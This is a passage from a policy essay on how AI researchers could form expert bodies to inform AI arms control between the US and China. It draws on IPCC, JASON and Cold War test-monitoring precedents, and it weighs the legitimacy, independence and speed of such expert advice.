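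Bommasani recommends three inexpensive trials: a year-round working group, a track for papers that try to settle disputed questions, and public debates with surveys before and after. The first topics could be which evaluations are reliable enough for regulators to use, and whether compute is a good way to decide which models a law covers. Both are sensible choices because laws already depend on the answers. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires "state of the art" evaluations of some models, but researchers have not agreed which tests qualify.

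The model for giving AI experts comparable authority and access is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its authors try to reach agreement through discussion instead of voting, and use standard terms for probability when they remain uncertain. Governments edit the summary of each report line by line, but scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the evidence.

Bommasani answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by pointing out that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first. Researchers who disagree about the danger can still agree on what to measure. This argument is persuasive for evaluations but less so for catastrophic risk, because experts disagree most about extreme possibilities, and Bommasani concedes that a search for consensus can play these down. NeurIPS also depends heavily on industry for money, attendees and leaders. Bommasani thinks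 rules like those for reviewing papers could manage this conflict of interest. But a reviewer can decline to judge a colleague's paper, which would be harder to replicate here because few senior AI researchers have no ties to industry.

A smaller learned society might be better at private talks with China. In 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences set up a committee on arms control, which met Soviet scientists and later Chinese ones. A similar committee on AI could meet members of the Chinese academies every year, even when official relations are poor.

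In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that AI researchers should do more than form opinions and should work with diplomats and military strategists in a wider epistemic community. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another of the Energy Department's laboratories. They argue that arms control specialists lack the tools to deal with military AI. Inspectors once used neutron detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same, but nobody can measure whether an AI model would escalate a war.

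Researchers would gain access to officials this way. But a wider membership is less likely to share the causal beliefs and tests of validity that Haas's definition requires. It may be better to keep the two groups separate but have them meet often. Fujimoto and Benz also accept that states may refuse to make military systems transparent. Training runs for civilian models are probably an easier place to begin.

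### Should experts have this authority?

Expert advice can hide choices that belong to the public. A committee that limits training above 10²⁵ FLOP has already decided that controlling large models matters more than, say, preventing job losses, which no inspector would check for. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The right pace depends partly on who gains and who bears the risks, and researchers have no special authority on that.

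During the Cold War, the people of eastern Kazakhstan lived with fallout from the Semipalatinsk test site but had no seat in any of the expert talks. They began a mass protest movement in 1989, and the site closed in 1991. An arrangement between American and Chinese AI experts could similarly leave out most of the people it affected. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) insist in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* that AI governance must be globally inclusive.

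The usual reply, that experts would only supply facts, works quite well for the inspection example, where scientists calculate the odds and politicians choose the number of visits. It works less well earlier in the process, when somebody decides which facts to collect. Legislatures and public hearings could help set the questions, and experts could publish the value judgements in their advice separately from the measurements. But too much political involvement would also damage the advice. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes the balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy as fragile, and warns that institutions wither when they lose it.

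Another weakness of a cleared panel is that its members depend on the officials who let them in. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency ended JASON's contract after the group refused to admit people the agency had picked. In 2019 another Pentagon office declined to renew its sponsorship of JASON, and the nuclear security agency temporarily took over. The Federation of American Scientists (2020) reports that Congress then told the Pentagon to keep using the group. Outsiders can seldom judge whether such pressure changes JASON's advice, because its meetings are closed and most of its reports are secret.

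The American AI testing centre may face similar pressure. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (PBS News, November 2026), an Associated Press story, said that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. This may have given the staff access to power, but a president's critics will trust their findings less.

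Congress could protect a panel by giving it fixed terms, several years' funding and the right to publish an unclassified summary of any dissent. Wilson's critique of the Cold War advisers suggests that members should also have to disclose their contracts. But a government should not rely only on experts with clearances. Scientists outside government can act when officials will not, as the seismologists did when they went to Kazakhstan in 1986. People with clearances usually have to report their foreign contacts, which makes it harder for them to build friendships with Chinese colleagues.

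The third objection is that experts could take too long to agree. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body in Geneva, spent two decades developing and testing ideas for the network that now monitors nuclear tests. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, then after two years a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would permit a model that had once needed 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If experts took twenty years to agree on a limit, the technology it was written for would no longer exist.

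Much of the delay in the Cold War was political, though. The Geneva conference took less than eight weeks, and the first joint explosion came eleven months after the foreign ministers agreed to try one. Daley wants AI experts to work in short cycles and revise their findings often. An agreement could also give every threshold an expiry date, so that negotiators would have to update it. Experts would do best to focus on power supplies, cables and chips, which change more slowly than models. These measures would not help if a dangerous ability appeared before the first cycle ended, or if developers no longer needed large training runs to produce one.

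### When AI systems do the research

AI systems could weaken human experts' authority by making their knowledge less scarce. An official who can ask a capable model how someone might hide a training run may see little need for a committee of professors. But the model would probably belong to one of the companies under inspection, and a Chinese official would have no reason to trust an American model, so people would still have to check the answer.

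AI experts can gain authority most easily when an answer comes with a proof. Taylor set up the American testing centre and now runs an AI company. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Taylor contrasts recent AI results in mathematics, which came with proofs that others could check, with the much weaker checks on whether AI systems are safe. Taylor wants public, standardised testing tools that include formal reasoning checks.

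An AI system might prove that the data a monitoring device sends to inspectors could reveal no more than a certain amount of information. Engineers in Washington and Beijing could each check the proof with their own software, without trusting the AI system or the company that owned it. Human experts would gain authority because they could cite a result their rivals had also checked. But the proof would hold only under its assumptions. It could not show that the factory had built the device as designed, or that nobody had run a second cable out of the building.

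AI tools could also let more people look for flaws in monitoring schemes, a job that once needed a large laboratory. A university group in Brazil or Kenya could do it, although it would still need access to the designs and enough computing power. If many independent groups tried and failed to break a design, governments would have better evidence that it worked than any one committee could give them.

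Fujimoto and Benz suggest that AI models could participate in epistemic communities and help adversaries manage conflicting aims. Membership seems the wrong role for them. The experts Haas describes share values and withdraw from the debate if the evidence undermines their beliefs, and nobody can yet verify that a model would do either. Berke and colleagues want humans to remain accountable for judgements in nuclear and biological verification even when AI tools help to make them. The same rule would suit AI agreements. If a monitoring system indicated that China had carried out an illegal training run, Chinese officials would want to question a person who could explain the evidence and admit a mistake.
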